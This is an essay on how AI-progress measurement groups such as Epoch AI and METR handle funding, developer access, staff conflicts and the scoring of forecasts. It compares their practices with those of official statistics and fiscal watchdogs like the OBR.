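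In January 2025 a post on the forum LessWrong complained that many of the more than 60 mathematicians who contributed problems had not known about OpenAI's role. Epoch AI's agreement would have allowed it to tell them that an AI company was paying, so the contract only partly explains why they were not told. Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch AI admitted that the group should have pushed harder for openness.

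He also said OpenAI had agreed not to train its models on the problems. But the agreement was verbal, and outsiders couldn't check it. Elliot Glazer, Epoch AI's lead mathematician, believed OpenAI's reported score was accurate but said Epoch AI couldn't vouch for it until it had tested the model on a held-back set of problems, which was still being developed. The released version of o3 scored about 10% when Epoch AI tested it that April. The lower score doesn't show that OpenAI cheated, because OpenAI may have used more computing power and a different version of the model in its own test.

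The holdout set was to contain 50 of the 300 problems. OpenAI would own them and see the questions, but not the solutions. Withholding the solutions stops a company from training a model on Epoch AI's answers, though it could still pay mathematicians to solve the questions.

Fifty problems are also too few to detect a moderate amount of cheating. If a model solves a share $p$ of $n$ problems, the standard error of its score is about

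$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

Suppose a model scores 25% on the 250 open problems and 15% on the 50 held back. The standard errors are 2.7 and 5.0 percentage points, which combine to give 5.7 points for the difference. The 10-point gap is less than twice that, so chance could plausibly explain it. A score of 5% on the held-back problems would be much stronger evidence. This comparison assumes that the two sets are equally hard, which would need checking.

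Epoch AI promised to tell future contributors about industry funding and data access before they took part, and to disclose sponsors and data agreements publicly without being asked. These are good promises, and they address the lack of disclosure that embarrassed it, but they don't prevent it from signing another contract under which a developer owns the test. Georgiou's rule for governments is that politicians may decide which statistics to produce, but statisticians decide how to produce them. By that standard, OpenAI could reasonably commission a very hard mathematics test, but should not have controlled who saw the questions or when the public learned of its involvement.

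### Who pays Epoch AI and METR now

Epoch AI publishes more about its money than many research groups do. On 1 November 2026, its *Funders* listed donations of at least $70,000, nearly all with amounts. The stated amounts total $50.1 million, of which $47.8 million, about 96%, came from Coefficient Giving, a grantmaker known as Open Philanthropy until 2025.

Coefficient Giving's share of donations to Epoch AI rose from about 93% for those dated before 2026 to 98% for those dated 2026, which include its grant of $22.7 million that October. These shares exclude contract income, because Epoch AI doesn't give amounts for its contracts.

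Epoch AI's clients include several companies whose models it measures. In 2026 it audited FrontierMath data for OpenAI, helped with a verifier for a set of open mathematics problems, and tested a Google DeepMind system on FrontierMath. It evaluated models for xAI in 2025 and ran a small pilot for Anthropic in 2024. Investment firms such as Bridgewater have also hired it. When choosing partners, it considers whether it will have full editorial independence over anything it publishes and whether the work will be public, though it allows exceptions on publication.

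METR has no such contracts with AI companies and takes no money from them. It also refuses donations made by employees of frontier AI companies or at their direction. *FYI*, an older METR fundraising post, describes a less strict policy, under which METR was open to donations from AI company employees other than senior decision-makers, provided that these donations made up less than half of its funding. The ban is a real sacrifice, because those employees are among the richest people who care about METR's work, and METR has to compete with their employers for staff.

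METR's website lists many foundations and individuals as donors without giving amounts, so the list doesn't show how much METR depends on any one of them. METR promises to reduce conflicts of interest where it can and to disclose any that remain in its assessments of companies.

| | Epoch AI | METR | OBR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main source of money | Coefficient Giving | Many donors | The Treasury |
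| Money from those it assesses | Contracts with AI developers | None from AI companies | Nearly all of its budget |
| Other help from them | OpenAI's technical expertise for FrontierMath | Free use of models and access to unreleased ones | Data, models and officials' time |
| Published safeguard | Discloses sponsors and data agreements | Refuses donations from frontier company staff | Parliament can see its budget |

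The OBR shows that a body can be fairly independent of the organization that funds it. But the OBR is backed by law, and a parliamentary committee would notice interference. Neither AI group has anything comparable, so the terms of their grants and contracts matter more.

### One donor and two budgets

Separate budgets for measurement and forecasting would make it harder for Epoch AI's managers to take money from a dull but necessary data project to pay for a popular forecast. That would help with the problem Statistics Norway faced when its head tried to move researchers. It would do very little about a donor who funds both, because the measurement team would know that a donor annoyed by a forecast could refuse to renew the measurement grant.

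Donors can also have forecasts to defend. Ajeya Cotra worked for Open Philanthropy when she released a long and influential forecast of transformative AI in 2020. There is no sign that the foundation has ever pressed Epoch AI to produce a particular result, and a foundation that cares about AI has good reasons to want accurate numbers. But its grantees can guess that it would probably find rapid progress more interesting than a plateau.

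Capping any one donor's share would be the simplest answer, but a 50% cap would be unrealistic for Epoch AI. Epoch AI's other donors would have had to give another $45.6 million to match Coefficient Giving's $47.8 million. Otherwise, Epoch AI would have had to turn down most of its money and do far less work.

A version of Georgiou's delay seems more practical. Suppose measurement costs $5 million a year and the donor pays for each year three years ahead. In January 2027 it pays for 2030, having already paid for 2027 to 2029. If it stops giving later in 2027 because it dislikes a result, the team still has $15 million for 2028 to 2030 and plenty of time to find another donor. The donor has to put up more money at the start, and it loses some control, which is the purpose of the delay. Five years would be too long in a field that changes this fast, but three should be manageable if the money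 is unrestricted, because the group could spend it on whatever tests it then needed.

The grant should cover measurement in general, with no conditions about results or continued forecasting. Grants for a single project are less secure, because a donor can let funding for an inconvenient series expire while still looking generous. The head of measurement needs protection from dismissal. The group's board could agree to remove that person only for misconduct or inability to do the job, and to publish its reasons. No donor or developer would vote on the decision. Coefficient Giving generally encourages would-be board members to consider acting as observers instead, which is a sensible default for a large donor.

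### When access matters more than cash

METR needs OpenAI's cooperation to test a model that nobody else can use, although it doesn't need OpenAI's money. METR has long acknowledged this problem, and in an old fundraising post it listed free access to models as a conflicting incentive.

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) gives the clearest account of the effects of this dependence. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models and to private information about how the companies used and monitored those models. In an improvement on some earlier agreements, the companies had no right to approve the public report. METR sent them a draft a week before publication and made only minor edits in response.

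The companies had other forms of influence. Any company could have left the exercise silently before approving the use of its information. Companies could also redact private information, and METR noted a redaction only when it judged it highly relevant to its conclusions. METR sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant. It also tried not to invite comparisons between companies, and says its need for good working relationships affected some of these choices.

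METR stands by its conclusions and deserves credit for disclosing all this. No other source in this comparison describes so precisely how a measurer's judgement shifts in favour of the people it depends on. A reader commented under the report that the evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation. For a risk report the compromises may be worth it, because the alternative was probably no access at all. They would do much more damage to a trend. METR can't measure progress without comparing models, and a company that could withdraw after seeing a bad score would make the trend look faster than it was.

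One remedy is to name the participants before testing begins, so that everyone notices if one leaves, though some companies might then refuse to join. For its time-horizon trend, METR could do better by including only models that anyone can use and paying for that use itself. Developers could still change their prices or terms, but they would have no special favour to withdraw. If that cost too much, METR could publish the market value of the free access each company gives it, as it might for a donation.

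METR accepts no compensation for its risk assessments and is financially more independent than Epoch AI, but it relies more on the companies it assesses. Epoch AI can calculate the ECI from other people's published scores, whereas METR needs the companies' permission to assess unreleased models. Losing that permission could end this part of METR's work within a day, while losing one of its many donors would probably only reduce it. Epoch AI receives nearly all its donations from one donor, so funding matters more than access for its work.

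Secrecy can make either kind of dependence worse. According to METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026), the policy that protects unreleased models also assigns a confidentiality level to information about funding and relationships with AI companies. Some of this information has to stay private during negotiations, but once a result is public, readers should be able to see any term that gave a company a say over the test, the timing or the text.

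### What staff may own

Official statisticians face rules on their own money as well as their employer's. After the cotton scandal, the US made it a crime for officials with unpublished crop information to trade in the crop before the information was released. The maximum sentence is now ten years in prison. In Britain, the Civil Service Management Code bars civil servants from taking part in decisions that could affect the value of their private investments, and from using what they learn at work for private gain. The code covers staff at the ONS and the OBR.

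AI trend groups could copy Coefficient Giving's policy on staff trading. Staff may not trade shares on a restricted list or use important nonpublic information to trade, and bets on prediction markets count as investments. The policy exempts index funds, since a person who owns a small piece of hundreds of companies gains little from a favourable score for one of them. Some AI evaluators also publish their norms. Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) says the field should model itself on larger, established industries.

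Epoch AI owns AI and semiconductor stocks as part of a diversified portfolio. It argues that any gains would give it more money in the scenarios where its work matters most. This is a sensible hedge, because a group that studies AI will have more to do if AI advances quickly. But it also means that Epoch AI makes money when investors become more excited about the progress it measures. A similar argument would be an odd reason for USDA's crop statisticians to hold corn futures.

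Epoch AI's holdings probably have a negligible effect on its figures, and a broad index fund would hold many of the same companies anyway. Still, Epoch AI could avoid the question by giving up its deliberate bet on AI. If it keeps the hedge, it should publish the size of the holdings each year and exclude anyone who controls the ECI from the investment decisions.

Staff members' shares in private AI companies are a harder problem. Former employees of a developer may own shares that they can't easily sell, and a strict ban on owning them would exclude some of the best-qualified people. Keeping these people away from their old employer's models isn't enough, because a low score for a rival could help them just as much. People with such holdings could advise on tasks and check code, but they shouldn't have the final say on tasks, models or the trend line.

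The same goes for anyone negotiating a job with a developer. They should tell the group when talks begin, not when they accept an offer, and stop making decisions about the measure until the talks end. This could be awkward in a small group whose staff often get offers, so it seems better to apply the rule from the first serious conversation about a particular job than from a recruiter's email.

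## Scoring forecasts and submitting to outside review

Rules on money and jobs give a group fewer reasons to distort a number, but they don't show whether its forecasts are good. Someone has to compare old forecasts with what happened, under rules the forecaster can't change afterwards. Each forecast needs a date, to show what the forecaster could have known at the time. It also needs a named source for the actual result and a rule on which version of that figure counts if it is revised. The forecaster has to publish the score even when it is embarrassing.

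### A £65 billion error in four parts

The OBR announced the day and hour of its 2026 evaluation beforehand, so it couldn't quietly put off a bad result. The evaluation covers forecasts for the financial year 2024-25. In March 2024 the OBR forecast that the government would borrow £87 billion that year, but actual borrowing was £152 billion. Its March 2023 forecast was about as far off, at £85 billion.

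The OBR sorts such errors by cause. Policy changes are decisions that ministers announced after the forecast, counted at their original estimated cost. Economic factors are surprises in things like inflation and wages. Classification changes arise when the ONS moves an item into or out of the public sector. The OBR calls whatever remains a "fiscal forecasting difference", which includes the effects of faulty models and poor judgement.

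It publishes this split separately for receipts and spending. Subtracting the receipts effects from the spending effects gives the split for borrowing, where a plus sign means the government borrowed more than the OBR expected.

| Cause (£ billion) | March 2023 forecast | March 2024 forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Policy changes | +53 | +25 |
| Economic factors | −28 | −2 |
| Classification changes | +2 | +2 |
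| Fiscal forecasting differences | +39 | +40 |
| Total | +66 | +65 |

In its summary, the OBR attributes its errors largely to the energy price shock of 2022 and the policy responses to it. That is defensible, because ministers raised spending partly to make up for inflation. But few people who read only the summary would guess that the unexplained remainder was the largest part of the March 2024 error. The direct effects of the economy almost cancelled out that year, since higher wages and prices raised tax receipts and spending by about the same amount.

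The split also depends on the OBR's modelling. Where it couldn't work out directly how the economy affected a tax, it assumed that receipts grow by 1.1% for every 1% of growth in the cash value of GDP. A different assumption would change how much money is attributed to "economic factors" rather than to the remainder, and so how much sounds like bad luck rather than a mistake.

Splitting the error is still well worth doing, because a small total error can hide large errors that offset each other. Total receipts came within £0.4 billion of the March 2024 forecast, but economic factors had added about £20 billion and forecasting differences had taken away about £20 billion. As a share of GDP, the same receipts were 2.1 percentage points below forecast, largely because the ONS had since raised its estimates of GDP in earlier years.

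The OBR also chooses which forecasts to score. Its five-year comparison would normally have used the March 2020 forecast, but the OBR finished that one before anyone understood the scale of the pandemic. It used a July 2020 scenario instead, and acknowledges that this wasn't an official forecast. The substitution is sensible, but every forecaster has an incentive to replace a bad forecast with a better one. The OBR included the figures from the March 2020 forecast in its supplementary tables, so readers can score that one too.

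The evaluation also helps settle arguments with critics. Some economists had told Parliament's Treasury Committee that the OBR underestimates how much extra government spending raises demand. If they were right, the OBR's October 2024 forecast for 2025 growth should have been too low, because that month's Budget raised spending sharply. The OBR forecast 2% and the ONS measured 1.4%. This is only weak evidence against the critics, because the OBR can't separate the effect of the Budget from those of American tariffs and many other factors.

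### Bringing in an outside reviewer

A yearly evaluation shows how far off the forecasts were, but not whether the institution is forecasting the right things or whether anyone can use the results. In 2025 the OECD, an organization of mostly rich countries that publishes the principles that guide fiscal watchdogs, reviewed the Scottish Fiscal Commission's performance. The Commission says the review's recommendations helped shape its plan for 2025 to 2028, which aims to make its forecasts more useful to Parliament, the media and the public.

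Laura van Geest reviewed the OBR that same year. The OBR cites her eighth recommendation by number when it explains why it will keep publishing scenarios alongside its main forecast. According to its *Headline news*, the OBR has also published a list of research topics that builds on her review. Numbered recommendations let a reader go down the list and see which ones the institution has ignored.

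The OBR gave the Treasury a final copy of its evaluation two working days before publication. The Commission shows outside organizations its near-final reports so they can comment on the facts. AI companies have had much more control over reviews of their work. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that after METR's investigation at Anthropic, from 12 August to 29 October 2026, the company removed most of the evidence METR considered most useful. Anthropic said the information could help other developers go faster.

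The published policies of METR and Epoch AI deal mainly with money, disclosure and confidentiality. Those rules matter, but readers couldn't check METR's main finding even though METR took no money from Anthropic. A standard for independent evaluators should also cover who picks the reviewer, who may cut the text, and whether the reviewer can say what is missing. A trend group that invites a review of its own work can offer better terms than Anthropic did, because most of what it would want to keep confidential is its own test material.

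### The panel that forecast 3.4 hours

The simplest way to keep forecasters from measuring the outcome themselves is to have them forecast a figure that someone else produces. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives an example. The institute regularly surveys AI experts, members of the public and "superforecasters", people with a very good forecasting record. Between 20 April and 11 May 2026, it asked them to forecast the longest 80% time horizon that any model would reach by the end of the year. METR's highest figure was then 1.5 hours. The median forecast was 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among members of the public.

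Going from 1.5 to 3.4 hours takes 1.18 doublings, or one doubling every 216 days over the 255 days from the start of the survey to the end of the year. The experts therefore expected slower growth than METR's long-run trend for the 50% horizon, which is one doubling every 196 days, and much slower than its trend since 2024.

On 8 May METR published an 80% horizon of 3 hours 6 minutes for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. That left 18 minutes between the latest measurement and the median expert forecast, with almost eight months to go. The panel doesn't control METR's tasks, so it can't adjust them to fit its forecast.

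The survey was still open, though, and anyone who answered in its last three days could have seen the result, so the medians may mix forecasts made with and without it. Giving a separate median for the answers that arrived before 8 May would fix this. The institute and METR also worked together on a pilot survey of eight experts and ten superforecasters, reported in METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025). This collaboration seems harmless, but any statement about their independence should mention it.

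Once the year is over, the error will be easier to understand in days than in hours. If $F$ is the forecast, $A$ the outturn and $T$ the doubling time, then

$$\text{days too slow} = T \log_2 \frac{A}{F}$$

If the best model reached 6.8 hours, the experts' median forecast would be one doubling too low, an error of about three months at a doubling time of 89 days.

In another question from the same survey, by contrast, the panel both makes the forecast and supplies the outturn. The question asks for the chance that, before 2100, more than half of the panel will agree that artificial general intelligence exists. The median expert says 80%. This may be the best approach for a concept with so many definitions, but such questions are easy to misread. A reader found an error in how the institute had handled a similar question in an earlier survey, and a blogger called titotal published a full explanation.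 The institute then revised its report, according to comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*.

### METR's staff and the 16-hour question

Nikola Jurkovic informally polled METR's staff on how high METR's 50% time horizon would be by the end of 2026, provided that METR still reported "something analogous to today's time horizon metric". Twelve people gave an average probability of 68% that it would surpass 16 hours, and ten gave an average of 29% that it would surpass 32 hours. About half of the respondents were technical researchers.

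Jurkovic's post has no visible date, but a copy of a prediction market page from 16 December 2025 already quotes it. The highest published horizon that a commenter on the poll mentioned was 2 hours 42 minutes.

The usual way to mark such a forecast is the Brier score. If $p$ is the probability and $o$ is 1 when the event happens and 0 when it doesn't, the score is

$$(p-o)^2$$

Lower is better, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25.

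| Answer | 68% for more than 16 hours | 29% for more than 32 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| No | 0.46 | 0.08 |
| Ambiguous | No score | No score |

Forecasters get their best expected Brier score by reporting the probability they actually believe. Lower scores are better, and someone who believes an event has a 68% chance can expect to score 0.22 by saying 68% and 0.27 by saying 90%. Statisticians call scoring rules with this property proper, and Nguyen and Fithian used a set of them to test their own estimates of time horizons.

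The averages make the staff look a little more accurate than they were individually. If half of them had said 96% and the other half 40%, the average would still be 68%. With a yes outcome, that average would score 0.10, while their individual scores would average 0.18.

In May METR reported that Mythos Preview had a 50% horizon of at least 16 hours. Only five of METR's 228 tasks were that long, according to The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos*. Most people would take the result as a yes to the poll's first question, which asked about surpassing 16 hours, though a strict reader could object that "at least 16" includes exactly 16. The result did not settle the question about 32 hours.

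METR's November update changed the mix of tasks, so someone now has to decide whether the new measure is analogous to the old one. If it is, the new figure could confirm or overturn the poll's "yes"; otherwise, the poll may have no answer. Jurkovic anticipated this problem and reported that staff put the chance of a usable answer at only about 60%, because METR had too few tasks longer than eight hours.

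Ordinary corrections can also affect how forecasts score. A commenter, tdko, noted that METR's March 2026 correction cut Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon from 14.5 hours to 12. To reach 16 hours, a model needed a horizon about 10% longer than Opus 4.6's before the correction and a third longer after it. The same correction slightly raised the 80% horizons, so it would have helped someone who had bet on a high 80% figure.

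The level of the horizon is uncertain in any case. ErnestScribbler estimated that if METR's human times were all wrong by as much as individual people typically differ, every horizon would move by a factor of 2.3. The true value behind a 16-hour reading could then be anywhere from 7 to 37 hours. The doubling time barely changed in the same analysis, so forecasts of growth over a fixed set of dates should be easier to score fairly than forecasts of reaching a threshold.

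Outsiders handled the same difficulties in Manifold's *Best AI time horizon by August 2026, per METR*, the market whose page quotes the poll. The market covered models released by 31 August and allowed METR two more months to measure them. It would use METR's headline figure, and cancel all bets if METR's tests changed too much to compare results. Those are good rules, but they didn't cover a reading with no upper limit. "At least 16 hours" fits both of the market's top categories, 16 to 24 hours and 24 hours or more.

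In the December copy, traders gave a 15% chance of 16 hours or more, while METR's staff gave 68%. But the staff's forecast ran four months longer, enough time for another doubling on the fast trend, so it is fairer to compare their 68% with the 57% chance that traders gave to 8 hours or more. On that basis, the staff were only somewhat more bullish than the traders, and their forecast doesn't suggest that they had secret information or meant to steer the result.

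### What happens when awkward forecasts disappear

A group that decides which of its forecasts count can improve its record without changing any measurements. Suppose it makes ten forecasts at 70% and only five come true. Its average Brier score is 0.29, worse than the 0.25 it would have scored by saying 50% every time. If it then excludes two of the five failures as ambiguous, which might be reasonable in each case, its average falls to 0.24 and it appears to have some skill.

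This is why the person who decides shouldn't have a forecast at stake. Jurkovic's work shows how easily roles can overlap in a small field. Lifland and Jurkovic (2025), in *Timelines Forecast*, gave a substantial chance that AI systems would become superhuman coders in or before 2027. Jurkovic later polled METR's staff about METR's own measure, and is a listed contributor to the November update by Kinniment and colleagues. Nothing suggests this overlap affected any number.

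METR could also have a shared bias that no individual disclosure would reveal. In a poll Jurkovic ran earlier as an intern, more than half of METR's employees thought AI would probably be able to do 95% of remote jobs before the end of 2030. If most people in a group expect rapid progress, approval from a colleague without a published forecast won't remove that bias, and only an outsider can correct for it.

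Here is how METR could have recorded the 16-hour forecast so that somebody else could mark it. The date and the rules are invented.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Forecast | 68%, made on 1 December 2025 |
| Event | A model released by 31 December 2026 has a 50% horizon above 16 hours |
| Source | METR's public tracker, as it stands on 28 February 2027 |
| Version | The version in use on the forecast date, or its replacement if METR retires it |
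| Readings without an upper limit | "At least 16 hours" counts as yes |
| No comparable figure | An outsider decides, and the forecast stays on the list as unresolved |
| Score | Brier score, published by 31 March 2027 |

### Is AI 2027 ahead of schedule or behind?

A longer forecast can be scored against many outcomes, and people can pick the one they like. AI 2027 is a scenario from the AI Futures Project in which AI quickly learns to do its own research and overtakes people. In November 2026 two commentators scored it against different evidence. thezvi used METR's finding that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before to conclude that reality was several months ahead of the scenario. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, used data on how OpenAI and Google use AI in their own work. He found that AI 2027 had greatly overestimated the length of real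 research tasks that AI can do, and that the overestimate was growing.

METR and Naam may both be right about their own evidence. METR warned that its figure came from tasks whose results are easy to check, which could exaggerate the real improvement. Naam argues that most real work is messier than those tasks. He used little if any data from Anthropic because it hadn't published enough detail, so the company's decision about what to release helped determine the grade. Neither outturn is fully independent, since one relies on evidence that Anthropic redacted and the other on figures the companies produced about themselves.

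The AI Futures Project keeps a fairly good record of how its views have changed. The *Timelines Forecast* behind the scenario is still online, with dated notes at the top. Lifland had lengthened his timelines somewhat after feedback, according to a note from May 2025, and a December note links to a replacement model. When the group revised its forecasts in early 2026, it admitted that coding agents had improved faster than it expected over the previous three to five months. Daniel Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland cut his to 4.5. By August their dates had moved only slightly earlier, according to *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026).

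They gave three reasons for the faster doubling time: METR's new version showed a faster trend, new models had kept up the pace, and they had analysed the old data further. An evaluation in the OBR's style would quantify each one. Suppose someone had forecast in December 2025 that the best horizon would double from 289 minutes to 578, and METR later measured 800. The forecast would look 222 minutes too low. But METR's new version had raised the starting figure to 320 minutes, so the same forecast of one doubling would have come to 640. The change of method would account for 62 minutes of the error, and faster progress for the other 160.

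Kokotajlo also lowered his threshold for when AI could replace a company's programmers. He used to think this would need an 80% horizon of three years, but he changed that to one year because Claude Opus 4.6 impressed him. That could be a good judgement, but it brings the predicted date closer without any new measurement of the trend. A published score should show such changes separately, or readers will mistake a lower threshold for faster progress.

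### Applying the Code without being a statistical office

A group that wants to commit itself to rules like these can use the UK regulator's scheme for applying the Code of Practice voluntarily. *Producing quality, trustworthy and valuable information*, a post the regulator published with Spowage, explains that an organization should publish a statement of how far it complies and, where appropriate, where it doesn't. The organization can concentrate on the Code's three principles of trustworthiness, quality and value, because some of the detailed practices make sense only in the civil service. The post specifically recommends this for forecasts.

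The regulator won't check the claims, since its legal powers cover official statistics. It relies on other people to read the statement and challenge it. That makes the scheme weak against an organization that wants the Code's reputation without following the Code. It works better for an organization with knowledgeable and critical readers, and AI trend groups have many such readers.

The Scottish Fiscal Commission has used the scheme since 2018. Mairi Spowage, its deputy chief executive at the time, had relied on the Code as a government statistician, and she trained new staff in it before the Commission publicly committed to it. In its latest statement, which is only 16 pages long, the Commission names a lead official for the Code, sets out a checklist for models, and promises to review the whole document at least every three years. It also admits that its website only partly meets accessibility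 standards.

An organization that writes its own rules can also relax them. Spowage wrote that the Commission announced exact publication dates at least six weeks ahead, but in its 2025 statement the Commission promises a month's notice where possible. It also raised its thresholds for treating an error as material, from £5 million to £10 million for income tax and from £2 million to £5 million for social security. It says this was to account for inflation, but UK consumer prices rose by only about 24% in the five years to 2024-25, so inflation can't explain most of the increase. The new thresholds may be sensible for other reasons. Anyone can question the change because the Commission published the old values next to the new ones.

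### What an AI group's statement would say

No regulator has written a version of the scheme for AI, so the contents below are a proposal based on what the Commission does.

| Subject | What the AI group would state | Who could check it |
|---|---|---|
| Responsibility | Who answers for the statement, and whether that person has live forecasts | Any reader |
| Forecasts | Every staff forecast of the group's own measures, with its date, source, version and score | An outside forecasting body |
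| Methods | The code, the data and the choices that affect the trend most | Academic statisticians |
| Secret tasks | Why they are secret, and who outside the group has read them | A reviewer who promises secrecy |
| Earlier reviews | Each recommendation, and what the group did about it | The next reviewer |
| Gaps | Models it hasn't measured, rules it hasn't followed and conflicts it can't remove | Rival groups and critics |

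Volunteers already do much of this checking, but they check what interests them and can't see secret tasks or internal emails. A group would still need to pay for a proper review, perhaps every two years rather than every five, because AI changes so quickly.

The group shouldn't choose its outside reviewer by itself. It could ask two of its critics to propose names and agree not to veto more than one. The reviewer would need to read the tasks and interview staff without managers present, and would publish the report without needing the group's approval. The group could correct facts and remove test material, as long as the reviewer disclosed in the report how much the group had removed.

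The Forecasting Research Institute would be a natural choice to score the forecasts, since it already asks people about METR's measure. It would have to disclose its past work with METR, and it couldn't score its own panel's forecasts. Epoch AI could score those instead. METR's staff would have no vote on either organization's scoring.
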